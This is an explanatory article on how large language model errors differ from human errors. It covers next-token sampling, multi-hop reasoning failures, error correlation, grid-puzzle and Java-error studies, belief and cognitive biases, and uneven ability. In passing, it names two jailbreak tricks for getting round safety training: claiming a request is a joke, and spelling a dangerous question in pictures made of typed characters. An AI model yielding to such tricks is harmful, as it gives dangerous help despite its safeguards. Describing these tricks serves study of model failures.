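# How LLM failures differ from human failures, and why fluent output misleads people about them

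## How an LLM produces an answer and what a failure mode is

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text. Its developers then train it further to act as an assistant. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. They write code, and they answer questions and summarise documents in grammatical, well-organised prose. They also make mistakes, some of which a person might make and some of which would be strange from anyone who writes that well.

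An LLM's prose can look the same as a person's. Readers have long practice in guessing where a person's knowledge runs out, using hesitation and clumsy wording as clues. Whether those clues also work on an LLM depends partly on how it produces text.

### One prompt, followed through

In *ADAG* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model that Meta released in 2024, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?"

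Software first splits the question into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Each model has a fixed list of tokens, typically 50,000 to 200,000 entries long according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers outside computer science. In Llama's list, "Austin" with the space before it is one token, while rarer words are split into several. The model turns each token into a vector (a long row of numbers) and revises the vectors in a series of layers. Within each layer, an operation called attention moves information between positions in the text, and a second component then processes the information at each position. After the final layer, the model uses the vector for the last position to compute a score for every token in the list.

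A formula then converts the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has score *z_i*, its probability is exp(*z_i*/τ) divided by the sum of exp(*z_j*/τ) over all tokens *j*, where τ is a setting called temperature. For the Dallas question, "Austin" had a probability of 96.5%. It stayed at 96.5% when Arora and colleagues switched off a group of neurons tied to Hawaii, and in that run the next most likely tokens were "Texas" at 1.6%, "The" at 0.8% and "Oklahoma" at 0.6%.

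The system can always take the most probable token, but most systems draw one at random according to the probabilities. The temperature, τ, controls how often less probable tokens are drawn. "Austin" is about 60 times as probable as "Texas" at τ = 1, about 8 times at τ = 2, and about 3,600 times at τ = 0.5. Because the draw is random, the same model can answer the same question correctly one day and wrongly the next. Software appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the model produces a marker that means "stop".

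The probabilities come from pre-training. The model works through trillions of tokens, most of them from the web, and predicts the next token at each position. Its penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that followed. If that token was "Austin", a probability of 0.965 gives a penalty of 0.04, and a probability of 0.002 gives 6.2. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower the penalty. Nobody writes in a rule about state capitals; models learn their own strategies, which are "inscrutable" to their developers (Anthropic, 2025).

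This procedure reflects the truth only to the extent that the training text does. When that text contains little about a subject, the loop still produces a next token, and the result may be fabrication, meaning specific and plausible content without support. The training text also ends at a cutoff date. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, the cutoff was 30 September 2024.

After pre-training, a model continues text, so it might well follow a question with another question, as in a quiz. Post-training turns it into an assistant. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a handbook on post-training, divides it into three kinds. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference tuning then shifts it towards answers that raters prefer, often using a second model trained to predict the ratings. In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, a program checks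 the answer, for instance by running the model's code or comparing its result with a known one. An answer that merely reads well can get some reward from a rater but none from a unit test.

Apart from its parameters, the model can draw only on its context window, which is the text it can process at one time, up to a fixed number of tokens. For GPT-5 the limit was 400,000 tokens, of which 272,000 were for input. The window holds the question, the earlier conversation, any attached documents and usually some instructions from the company that runs the product. Barolo notes that models tend to give more weight to text at the beginning and end of the window than to text in the middle.

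Written-out reasoning, also called "chain of thought", uses this window. If the model must answer in one word, it has to get from Dallas to Texas to Austin in a single pass through its layers. If it first writes that Dallas is in Texas, the word "Texas" becomes part of the text and the next pass can use it. Many current models write out long reasoning of this kind before they reply.

Tool use brings in text from outside the model. The model writes a request in an agreed format, such as a search query or a few lines of code. Ordinary software carries out the request and pastes the result into the window, and the model continues from there. The model doesn't need a tool for the Dallas question, but it probably needs one to answer who is mayor of that capital today, because the mayor may have changed since the cutoff.

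### The four parts of a failure mode

A failure mode is a recurring way of going wrong. Describing one requires identifying its trigger, the resulting error, the signs that accompany the error, and the correction that removes it. The error alone is a poor description because the same error can have different causes. For example, someone who says Houston is the capital of Texas may have misheard the question or may believe it is, and repeating the question helps only if they misheard it.

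As a human example, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*. Most said yes, but the capital is Harrisburg. The trigger is a question about whether a state's most famous city is its capital when the capital is another city. The error is inferring that Philadelphia is the capital because it is large, historic and in Pennsylvania.

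Giving more weight to confident voters does not reliably correct the result. Scientific American's *Hive Mind* also reported this for misleading questions like this one. Any doubt among the people who got it wrong therefore did not reveal the error.

One fact can correct a single person. To correct a crowd, Prelec and colleagues also asked people to predict how many others would say yes, then chose the answer that was more popular than predicted, as MIT News described. If the question is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, people who know the capital is Harrisburg expect others to say yes, so "no" gets more votes than the crowd predicts. Suppose 65% vote yes and the average prediction was 75%. Then "no" has 35% against an expected 25%, and wins. Across the researchers' tests, this method made 22.2% fewer errors than picking the answer with the highest average confidence.

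The LLM example is similar to the Dallas question. In January 2026 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a test with questions such as "Which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died?" (He died at 86, and element 86 is radon.) The questions drew on facts that LLMs already have, and the models had to answer at once, without writing out any steps. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of the two-step questions right and Claude Opus 4 got 31%. On three-step questions they got 34% and 7%. Opus 4 did better than its successor, Opus 4.5.

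The trigger here is a question whose answer depends on an intermediate fact it leaves out, in a format that gives the model no room to write that fact down. The error is a wrong final answer from a model that could supply the separate facts. A reader who sees only a one-word reply gets no sign of the error, because "polonium" looks as plausible as the correct answer, "radon". The correction is to let the model write out the steps. After fine-tuning on invented facts, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o failed to combine two of those facts without writing out the steps, but did so with high accuracy when they wrote them out.

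Neither failure is obvious, but they need different fixes. The people who vote for Philadelphia are mostly missing a fact, whereas the model has the facts but fails to combine them. Telling Gemini when Tesla died would help with that one question but wouldn't fix the failure mode.

### Three senses of "human-like"

When people call a model's answers human-like, they may mean that it gives the same answers as a person, that it has the same error pattern (the same wrong answers on the same items), or that it produces its answers by the same process. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

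An LLM and a person who both answer one question correctly may still make different mistakes on a similar one. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Llama 3.1 8B and a schoolchild who knows the state capitals both answer "Austin". Arora and colleagues also ran a version of the question whose correct answer is Atlanta. They list 20 runs, each with a different group of neurons switched off. In 19 of them, the most likely next token was "Georgia", mostly with a probability between 55% and 81%. This doesn't prove an error, because "Georgia" may begin a longer sentence that ends correctly. But if the first word counts as the answer, the model named the state instead of its capital. A child who didn't know the answer would more likely guess another city.

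A shared error pattern would be stronger evidence, and researchers can measure it by giving people and models the same questions. But it would not show whether people and models make those errors through the same process. Suppose a model also answered that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. A person infers this from the city's fame. The model might do something similar, or it might produce the same answer because "Philadelphia", "Pennsylvania" and "capital" often appear near one another in its training text.

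Finding out how a model produces an answer requires examining its internal activity and changing it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes such experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. The researchers gave the model an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They then traced which internal features, patterns of activity that respond to particular concepts, led to "Austin". One route went from Dallas to Texas to Austin, while a shortcut skipped the Texas step. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento" instead.

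Arora and colleagues got a comparable result in Llama. When they switched off a group of neurons tied to capital cities, the model's top answer changed from "Austin" to "Texas", at 93.4%.

These interventions are good evidence that these models use an intermediate step to answer this prompt. They do not show that people do the same, and many Texans presumably just remember the answer. Lindsey and colleagues also say that their tracing gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published are successes. For most answers from most models, nobody knows the process in this much detail. A person can decide which answers to check without that detail, but does need to know the pattern of errors.

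### Schneier and Sanders's contrast

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, offer a much-repeated view of that pattern in their essay *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (January 2025). They start with the safeguards that societies have built around human error. Casinos rotate their dealers because attention fades, and hospital staff write on the limb before surgery and count the instruments afterwards. Such measures work because people make mistakes in familiar ways. Schneier and Sanders argue that LLMs' mistakes don't follow these familiar patterns, and that they differ from human mistakes more in their "weirdness" than in their frequency or severity.

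The argument contains at least four claims that someone could test.

1. A person's errors lie at the edge of what that person knows, while an LLM's are spread fairly evenly over all subjects. A model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats. If so, its error rate should hardly rise as questions get harder for people.
2. In a person one calculus mistake makes another more likely, and in an LLM it does not. The test is whether errors within a topic go together more than chance would produce at the same overall error rate.
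3. Human errors wax and wane with things like fatigue and distraction, while those of LLMs come at seemingly random times. Here one would repeat the same questions under varying conditions and see whether anything predicts the failures.
4. People who get calculus wrong also tend to say "I don't know", whereas an LLM is just as confident when it is wrong. This is a claim about calibration, the match between confidence and the share of answers that are correct.

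The first claim is less simple than it looks, because LLM errors may bear little relation to what people find hard and still be quite regular. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of the international scientific assessment of that name, lists counting objects and reasoning about physical space among the simple tasks that models fail. These errors cluster in particular kinds of task, though not the kinds that human difficulty would predict. Redwood Research's figures also show a pattern, falling steeply from two steps to three.

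The fourth claim is similarly ambiguous because "confident" might refer to the tone of the prose, a percentage the model gives on request, or the probabilities behind its tokens. Llama gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%, and in most of the altered runs it gave its first choice for the Atlanta question a much lower probability. A reader would see only one word in each reply. The claim about people also needs checking. On the Philadelphia question, people's errors came without a usable warning, though a single question cannot show how common that is.

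Schneier and Sanders acknowledge that some LLM failures resemble human ones. Small changes in wording can change an LLM's answer, and pollsters know that the same is true of people. Models guess familiar place names such as "America" even when the question is about somewhere more exotic, which they say is "perhaps" like the human habit of saying the first thing that comes to mind. Some tricks for getting round a model's safety training, such as claiming that a request is only a joke, resemble those of con artists, but others, such as spelling out a dangerous question in pictures made of typed characters, would fool no human.

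The essay relies on examples and does not measure error rates for people or for any particular model. A United Nations University blog post repeats the contrast, including the example of cabbages and goats, and strengthens the wording to "unwavering confidence", but adds no evidence. The essay also describes the models of January 2025. To correct errors, it suggests asking the same question many times in slightly different words and combining the replies, a method that suits a machine better than a colleague. This can only help where the errors vary with the wording, because if a model gives the same wrong answer every time, asking again just makes that answer look more certain.

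## Where human and LLM errors are alike

If LLM mistakes are as weird as Schneier and Sanders say, people and models should fail on different questions, and fail in different ways when they miss the same one. Researchers have tested both predictions on several kinds of task, and the results depend on the task and on how the researchers define similarity.

### Three tests of likeness

The simplest test is difficulty agreement. Researchers give people and a model the same items, then correlate the share of people who got each item right with the model's success on it. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means knowing one doesn't help predict the other. The calculation includes every item, even those that everyone gets right.

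Wrong-answer agreement measures how often two models, or a person and a model, give the same wrong answer to questions that both got wrong. It needs to be compared with the agreement expected by chance. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) shows the calculation for GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Both models missed 15 of the questions, and they picked the same wrong option on 10 of those (67%). The agreement expected by chance was 31%, estimated by shuffling each model's wrong answers among the questions, which preserves any general tendency to pick a particular option, such as B. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports agreement of about 60% across a large collection of models, which is a problem for anyone who uses one model to check another.

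In a classifier test, researchers train a program to guess whether an error came from a person or a model. The usual measure of how well it does this is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the program gives a randomly chosen model error a higher "model" score than a randomly chosen human error. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect sorting yields 1.

These tests can give different results for the same answer. Suppose a quiz asks for the capital of Pennsylvania, and many people write "Philadelphia" while a model writes "Pittsburgh". The question is hard for both, but their wrong answers differ. A classifier given only the description "large city in the right state" cannot tell the human answers from the model's, while one given the city's name can.

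### Soup, stoves and compass points

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, measured how much people and LLMs agree on which problems are hard, using problems that need no schooling. In one, some soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove, and the question is whether the soup gets warmer or colder. It gets colder, because it isn't on the stove. In another, a painting is north of Ali, and Ali turns around. The painting is still north of Ali.

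They wrote 433 such problems in 11 categories, each with two possible answers. The task is to choose the outcome in some problems and the cause of a given outcome in others. In January 2025 they collected answers online from 142 people, who each answered 55 problems. They had excluded another 20 who failed attention checks or answered too fast. They then gave the problems to 46 LLMs, from GPT-2 XL (2019) to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and Google's Gemma 4.

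People got 71% of the problems right, where guessing would get 50%. Gemma 4 12B, a small model that got 61% right, matched them most closely. Its margin on each problem was its score for the correct answer minus its score for the wrong one, so a positive margin means it favoured the correct answer. Across the 22 combinations of category and question form, Gemma's margin and people's accuracy correlated at 0.89.

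| Kind of problem | People correct | Gemma 4 12B's margin |
|---|---|---|
| An action changes an object's state | 92% | 15.7 |
| An action changes an object's position | 88% | 12.0 |
| An action leaves an object's state alone | 79% | 2.7 |
| In front or behind, distant landmark | 75% | 4.5 |
| An action leaves an object's position alone | 70% | −1.0 |
| In front or behind, nearby object | 67% | 1.3 |
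| Compass direction, distant landmark | 64% | −2.5 |
| Compass direction, nearby object | 58% | −7.3 |

The order is nearly the same in both columns, but the levels differ, and a correlation does not measure that difference. On compass questions, people did a little better than guessing, while Gemma on average favoured the wrong answer.

Changing one irrelevant word could greatly change the result. In a follow-up set, 79% of people recognized that coffee on the table gets colder when Ali turns on the stove, but fewer than 1% did when the coffee was replaced with stew. Gemma was even more sensitive to such swaps than people were, and its margins on this set correlated moderately with human accuracy (0.40).

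"Warmer" may not always be an error. A reader told that Ali turned on the stove may assume that Ali means to heat the stew, since otherwise there was little reason to mention the stove. Studdiford and Lupyan accept that the problems are somewhat ambiguous, so they asked for the more likely answer. On items like this one, the answer that people and models share may come more from a guess about what the story leaves out than from a failure to reason.

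Their explanation of the compass results also fits only partly. They suggest that a painting brings to mind a room, where nobody thinks in compass points, whereas Chicago brings to mind a map. If so, people should find "in front of" and "behind" easier with a painting than with a city, but they scored 67% with the painting and 75% with the city. Content clearly mattered, but distant landmarks were easier with both kinds of direction.

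Carelessness does not explain the human errors, because people tended to repeat them. The researchers tested a second group (the paper gives its size as 70 in one place and 49 in another) and later repeated the problems each person had missed. Scores on the two showings correlated at 0.60, and in the researchers' regression a first error raised the likelihood of a second by a factor of 3.84. Some participants also wrote out justifications for their wrong answers. The researchers looked for signs that some participants were LLMs and found no separate cluster of suspiciously model-like people.

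The best models, DeepSeek-R1 (a reasoning model from January 2025) and GPT-5.2, got 90% and 87% right. Their answers predicted human accuracy less well than those of weaker models, because these models avoided mistakes that people make. R1 still wrote longer reasoning on the problems that more people got wrong.

### Switching off parts of the model

To find what produces the likeness, Studdiford and Lupyan examined attention heads, the units that carry out attention within each layer. They wrote six variants of each problem. Three changed the answer, for example by replacing "north" with "south", and three kept it the same, for example by replacing "painting" with "mountain". They then ran the original problem while overwriting one head's activity with its activity from a variant, and recorded how far the model's margin moved. They classed a head as content-sensitive if the variants with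 the same answer moved the margin more, and as abstraction-sensitive if the variants with a different answer did.

Next they removed heads in growing numbers. Removing even a few content-sensitive heads sharply reduced Gemma's correlation with people. Removing abstraction-sensitive heads reduced it less than removing randomly chosen heads did. The result held across the 15 models that best matched people.

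This is good evidence that the likeness depends on heads that respond to subject matter. But content-sensitive heads tend to sit in earlier layers, so switching them off disturbs everything the model computes afterwards. It also reduced the models' accuracy more than switching off random heads did. The random heads came from anywhere else in the network, so random heads from the same layers would make a fairer comparison. A second analysis avoids this problem by measuring the heads' activity without changing it. Content-sensitive heads again predicted human accuracy better, although the advantage became small once the researchers controlled for category, word frequency and the model's own answers.

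The claim that people also solve these problems by matching patterns rests only on their behaviour, because researchers can't test it by switching off attention heads, as they can in a model.

### Wrong rules on grid puzzles

Two-option problems allow only one wrong answer, so they reveal little about how people and models go wrong. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) used puzzles from the ARC-AGI-1 set, which have an enormous number of possible wrong answers. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a hidden rule is applied. The solver must work out the rule and build the result for a new grid, cell by cell.

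The human answers came from an existing collection of more than 1,700 people's attempts. LeGris and colleagues first removed likely slips of the mouse, blank grids and plain copies, which left 6,261 distinct wrong grids. For each one they looked for a program that would produce it:

1. They start from a reference program that carries out the correct rule.
2. They give an LLM the puzzle, this program and one wrong grid, and ask it to edit a limited number of lines (two, four or eight) so that the program yields the wrong grid. It makes 15 attempts.
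3. They run every edited program and keep only those that reproduce the wrong grid. In grids of ten cells or more, up to two cells may differ.
4. They delete any lines that no longer affect the output.

In one puzzle, the correct rule turns every shape blue except the least common one, which becomes red. The most frequent wrong answer matches the output of a program that makes the rightmost shape red. That rule works on the first two examples but fails on the third. The LLM only suggests programs, and running them rules out the bad ones, so the method doesn't rely on the LLM's account of what a person was thinking. But a matching program doesn't show that the person followed its steps.

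The method reproduced 49% of people's wrong attempts and between 52% and 63% of the models'. The surviving programs tended to be too simple. On the 400 puzzles with human-written reference programs, the programs that reproduced people's errors were 19.1% shorter than the reference. The method itself causes some of this shortening. When the researchers ran it on correct grids as a control, the programs were 5.2% shorter, so the remaining 13.9 points reflect the errors. However, the method replaces lines and never adds steps, so it probably misses errors that make a rule more complicated, and the control cannot correct for that.

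LeGris and colleagues compared people with two open models that write out reasoning before they answer. They ran GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at three levels of reasoning effort. People solved 59.9% of the same puzzles in a single attempt.

| Model and setting | Puzzles solved | Extra shortening of error programs | AUC, model against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 11.9% | 0.58–0.61 |
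| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72.3% | 18.6% | 0.57–0.63 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51.0% | 23.3% | 0.68–0.77 (with low) |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25.0% | 29.3% | 0.68–0.77 (with medium) |

The models oversimplified in every setting, and more so in the weaker ones. The most common type of error was the same for people and models. They applied the right operation with the wrong feature, such as "rightmost" instead of "least common". This type made up 45% of the human errors that the method could reproduce and 43% to 64% of the models'. Both people and models also settled on rules that fit only some of the examples.

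The classifiers' only input was which of 160 basic operations each error program used more or less often than the reference. The researchers scored them on 56 puzzles where people and every model setting had made at least one error, and compared errors within the same puzzle. The three classifiers distinguished human errors from the models' pooled errors with AUCs of 0.65 to 0.69. For Qwen and for GPT-OSS at high effort, they were not reliably better than guessing. No single operation identified a model, but models inserted arithmetic into 10% to 16% of their error programs, against about 5% for people, while people more often skipped one step of drawing or recolouring.

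Even so, people and models tended to fail on different puzzles. The rank correlation between people's success rates and each model setting's was only 0.30 to 0.34. Between model settings it was 0.49 to 0.82, though half of those pairs compare GPT-OSS with itself at another effort level. People work with coloured squares while the models write rows of digits, which could make different puzzles hard for each.

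### Why the two studies seem to conflict

Studdiford and Lupyan found that the most accurate models match people less closely. LeGris and colleagues found that more accurate models make errors that are harder to tell from human errors. Both can be true, because the first result covers all the problems and the second covers only the errors the models still make.

As a model improves, its failures can become less correlated with people's, even if a larger share of them fall on questions people find hard. In an invented example, people generally fail 30 of 100 questions. A weak model fails 40, including 25 of those 30, while a strong model fails only 10, all of them among the 30. The correlation between the people's failures and the model's is 0.58 for the weak model but 0.51 for the strong one, because the strong model gets 20 questions right that people miss.

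In the grid study, puzzle difficulty for models was also only modestly correlated with difficulty for people. The correlation stayed between 0.30 and 0.34 while model accuracy ranged from 25% to 81%, so the puzzles that better models failed were no closer to the ones people failed. However, the errors those models still made were more human-like in form.

Even that finding needs some caution, because a real difference is harder to establish with fewer errors. On the 56 shared puzzles, the method could reproduce only 112 errors from Qwen and 128 from high-effort GPT-OSS, compared with 221 from GPT-OSS at medium effort and 206 at low effort. A classifier that used more than counts of operations might also separate the errors better.

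For someone checking a model's work, what people find hard is a fair guide to where a mid-sized model will make mistakes about everyday cause and effect, but a poor guide on grid puzzles. The errors themselves often look like ones a person would make.

### Java errors that look human one at a time

Keramati, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, compared single errors with whole sets of errors. Their data included more than 74,000 distinct faulty programs that first-year Java students at Virginia Tech wrote for 37 exercises in 2019. They asked five LLMs to write programs that a student might plausibly hand in, each with exactly one logical error. Because the models made these errors on request, the study tests how well they imitate human mistakes, not how they err unprompted.

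In the researchers' blind comparison, two annotators judged 205 real student programs and 196 programs by Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, which had criticised and revised its own drafts. The annotators mistook 83.7% of Claude's programs for human work and rated its errors as more plausible than the students', at 4.27 against 3.78 on a five-point scale.

The 83.7% is hard to interpret on its own because the paper does not report how often the annotators judged real student programs to be human-written. If they judged nearly every program to be human-written, the figure is weak evidence of skilful imitation. The plausibility scores are easier to explain, because annotators gave high marks to programs with a single recognisable misconception, and students' programs are often messier than that.

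The types of error differed much more. Faulty conditions and off-by-one or edge-case mistakes made up 68% of Claude's errors and 37% of the students'. The category "other", which covered wrong strategies and programs with several faults, accounted for 28% of the students' errors and 7% of Claude's. Mistakes about variable scope appeared in 5% of the student programs and in none of Claude's.

Those proportions are only a weak clue to who wrote a single program, but they are a strong clue when there are 20 programs from the same source. About 14 of Claude's 20 would fall into the two most common categories, compared with only about 7 of the students'. An AUC for single errors would miss much of this difference, and the same could be true of the grid puzzles.

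Part of the narrowness comes from the instructions. A model that must write exactly one error cannot produce a program with three, and Keramati and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement favours an idealised learner. But the requirement allowed mistakes about variables or types, and Claude hardly ever made those either.

More capable models did not imitate student errors better. The researchers measured how many changes to a program's structure were needed to turn each LLM error into the most similar student error. Claude Sonnet 4's errors needed about 16 on average with its best prompt. GPT-5's needed 81 or more with every prompt, even though GPT-5 writes better code. For all the models, LLM and student errors tended to differ more on exercises where students had struggled most.

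### Belief and logic

People often accept invalid arguments because they believe the conclusion, and reject valid ones whose conclusion they don't believe. Psychologists call this a content effect. For example, someone might accept the argument that all flowers need water and roses need water, so roses are flowers. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, since the same reasoning would make cats flowers. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) traces the effect in people back to experiments from the 1960s to 1980s, and cites several studies from 2024 and 2025 that found it in LLMs.

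Belief biases humans and LLMs towards the same wrong answer. The size of this bias now varies greatly between models. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) compares accuracy on arguments where logic and belief agree with accuracy on arguments where they conflict.

| Model | Logic and belief agree | Logic and belief conflict |
|---|---|---|
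| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.0% | 35.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0% | 98.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.2% | 98.4% |

Llama 3.2 3B, from September 2024, did worse than chance when logic conflicted with its training text. Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, had almost no such problem. Size does not explain the difference, because GPT-OSS-20B is much smaller than Llama 3.3 70B. Written-out reasoning alone does not explain it either, since the Qwen model reasons at length and still lost 28 points.

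### Classic biases

Content effects have shrunk in the best models, and so has at least one famous probability error, the conjunction fallacy. This is the mistake of judging two events together more likely than one of them alone, such as "rain and wind tomorrow" more likely than "rain tomorrow". *CogBias* (2026) reports that Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi found in 2024 that GPT-4 committed it about as often as people do. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) reports that Imannezhad and colleagues later found that GPT-5 committed it in 18.8% of judgments, compared with 58.5% for people.

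Newer models may show more human-like biases in preference even as they make fewer errors about belief and probability. People who have just received $1,000 tend to choose a sure extra $500 over a coin toss for another $1,000. People who have just received $2,000 tend to choose a coin toss that could lose them $1,000 over a sure loss of $500. The possible final sums are the same in both cases, so the wording changes the choice. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) put questions of this kind to models from 2023 and 2024. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one of six preference questions, and its successor Claude 3 Opus gave it to four. On ten questions about belief and probability, Gemini 1.0 Pro got two right and Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten. With so few questions, these results only hint at a trend, and the models are now old.

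*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, for six biases in management decisions. Each of its 30 scenarios has a plain version and one with an irrelevant push, such as an arbitrary number that could sway an estimate (an "anchor"). The model answers on a 7- or 11-point scale. The bias score is the difference between the average answers to the two versions, divided by the range of the scale. It is positive if the model's answers shift in the same direction as people's. For example, a move from 5 to 7 on the 11-point scale scores 0.2 if people's answers also rise.

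Only anchoring shifted the models' answers in the same direction as people's. All seven models showed the reverse of the human pattern for framing (presenting the same facts as gains or as losses), loss aversion, confirmation bias and sticking with a failing project. They were still biased in these cases, because an irrelevant feature changed their answers.

More reasoning didn't reliably reduce any of these biases. Telling the models to restate the numbers in the question before answering reduced anchoring in all five anchoring scenarios, but five are too few to be sure of the effect. The small number of scenarios also weakens the evidence for the reversals, and only the one for framing was statistically reliable. Kraishan also didn't test people on the scenarios. The "human direction" comes from the benchmark and the older literature, and people might not show all of these biases in these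 scenarios.

### Explaining the likeness

LLMs may make human mistakes because they learn from human text. For example, people write about stew on stoves, and both people and models expect stew to get warm. If so, the models pick up more than which words often occur together, because the newer models still predicted human accuracy when Studdiford and Lupyan controlled for the frequency of three-word sequences and for how predictable GPT-2 found each problem. Copying doesn't easily explain the reversed framing effect, since a model that simply absorbed human habits should show the human version. Perhaps models overcorrect because their training text also contains many warnings about framing, but Kraishan's data can't show that.

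Bini and colleagues conjecture that later training on human ratings makes models' preferences more human-like, while more data and computing power make their beliefs more accurate. They did not test either idea.

Studdiford and Lupyan favour pattern matching as the explanation. This mostly complements the first explanation by describing how the model uses what it learned. A system that responds to the whole situation, including familiar objects, will do well on ordinary cases and badly when an irrelevant detail suggests the wrong case. Work on logic partly supports this. According to the summary in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), Kim and colleagues (2025) found that LLMs learn ways of reasoning that are independent of content, but that these are entangled with knowledge of the world. Evidence is still lacking on the best models. Studdiford and Lupyan could not look inside GPT-5.2,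 so they don't know whether it avoids human errors through more abstract reasoning or better patterns.

LeGris and colleagues prefer to explain the errors by limited resources. Finding a rule that fits every example takes effort, and a solver that stops at "good enough" will end up with a rule that is too simple. Their evidence for models is close to an experiment. GPT-OSS's errors grew simpler as the researchers lowered its effort setting, and since its parameters and training stayed the same, training text alone cannot explain the difference.

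Their evidence about people is less direct. On the puzzles with human-written reference programs, people's partial rules fitted the first example on the screen more often than the last (41% against 17%), which suggests that people may have stopped checking early. The researchers point out that puzzle designers may put easier examples first. If that explained the difference, the models' partial rules should have shown the same pattern, but only those of GPT-OSS at high effort did. This slightly favours the early-stopping explanation.

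Limited resources do not explain anchoring as well, because extra reasoning did not remove it. Kraishan's models reasoned only briefly, with Claude averaging at most 620 tokens and GPT-5.1 about 118, so more reasoning might still have an effect. The difference between the tasks probably matters too. A solver can test a rule against a grid puzzle's examples and reject it, but a management scenario provides nothing to test an estimate against. Increasing a model's reasoning effort should lead to fewer and less crude mistakes on the puzzle, but there is little reason yet to expect a less biased estimate.

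## Why LLMs fail on tasks people find easy

Many of the errors described so far occur on tasks where people also make mistakes. But LLMs also fail on tasks that almost everyone finds easy, such as counting the letters in a word, and the same model may do well on questions that most adults get wrong. Researchers call this pattern "uneven ability" or "jagged intelligence", meaning that a model performs well on some tasks but fails on others that people judge similar or easier.

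### Uneven, weak or erratic

One wrong answer does not show that a model's ability is uneven, because the model may be weak at everything or may get the same question right on the next run. Telling these possibilities apart takes many questions and several runs of each. Suppose three models each answer 100 questions that people find equally hard.

| Model | Success on each question | Average | Variance between questions | Variance between runs |
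|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% on all 100 | 40% | 0 | 0.24 |
| B | 80% on all 100 | 80% | 0 | 0.16 |
| C | 100% on 80, 0% on 20 | 80% | 0.16 | 0 |

If *p_i* is the share of runs in which a model gets question *i* right, and *m* is the average of these shares, the total variance of its right and wrong answers is *m*(1 − *m*). This is the variance of *p_i* across questions plus the variation between runs, which is the average of *p_i*(1 − *p_i*). A is weak, B is erratic and C is uneven. B and C would get the same benchmark score, but asking a question twice would often reveal B's errors and never C's.

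C is also the hardest to use, because a user can't tell from its score which 20 questions to avoid. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), an economic analysis, starts from the problem that a model with a high average can still be hard to work with if its reliability changes from one question to the next.

Weak models can perform quite evenly across questions. Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, gave models from 2024 and 2025 155 open-ended science questions and counted the distinct, coherent ideas each model produced. Qwen2.5 produced few ideas on nearly every question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning averaged more than 30 per question, but its counts ranged from very low to very high. Part of that spread comes from the scoring, since a count without an upper limit tends to vary more as its average rises.

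### Consistent and random errors

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) splits model error into a consistent part, the bias, and a random part, the variance. In a simple version of the method, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. A model that gets a question right in 6 of 10 runs averages 0.6, so its squared bias is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 and its variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. These add up to the error rate of 0.40, so the random share of the error is 0.24/0.40, or 60%. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, none of its error is random.

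The researchers took at least 30 answers per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, all from 2025. The questions covered science, general knowledge and coding. The share of the error that was random rose with the amount of reasoning. To check whether this was only because hard questions make models both reason longer and guess more, the researchers also compared long and short answers to the same question. The longer half of the answers had a clearly higher random share of error at about the same accuracy.

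This partly answers Schneier and Sanders's claim that LLM errors come at seemingly random times. Many errors do vary from run to run, but the length of the reasoning helps predict which runs will contain them. The length may not cause the errors, because a run may go wrong first and then grow long.

Model size had a less clear effect. In larger Qwen3 models, the random share fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones. Arithmetic may explain some of the rise, because in the simple version above, the random share for a single question equals the success rate on it. If a model improves from 10% to 60% on a hard question, its random share also rises from 10% to 60%, even though it makes fewer errors.

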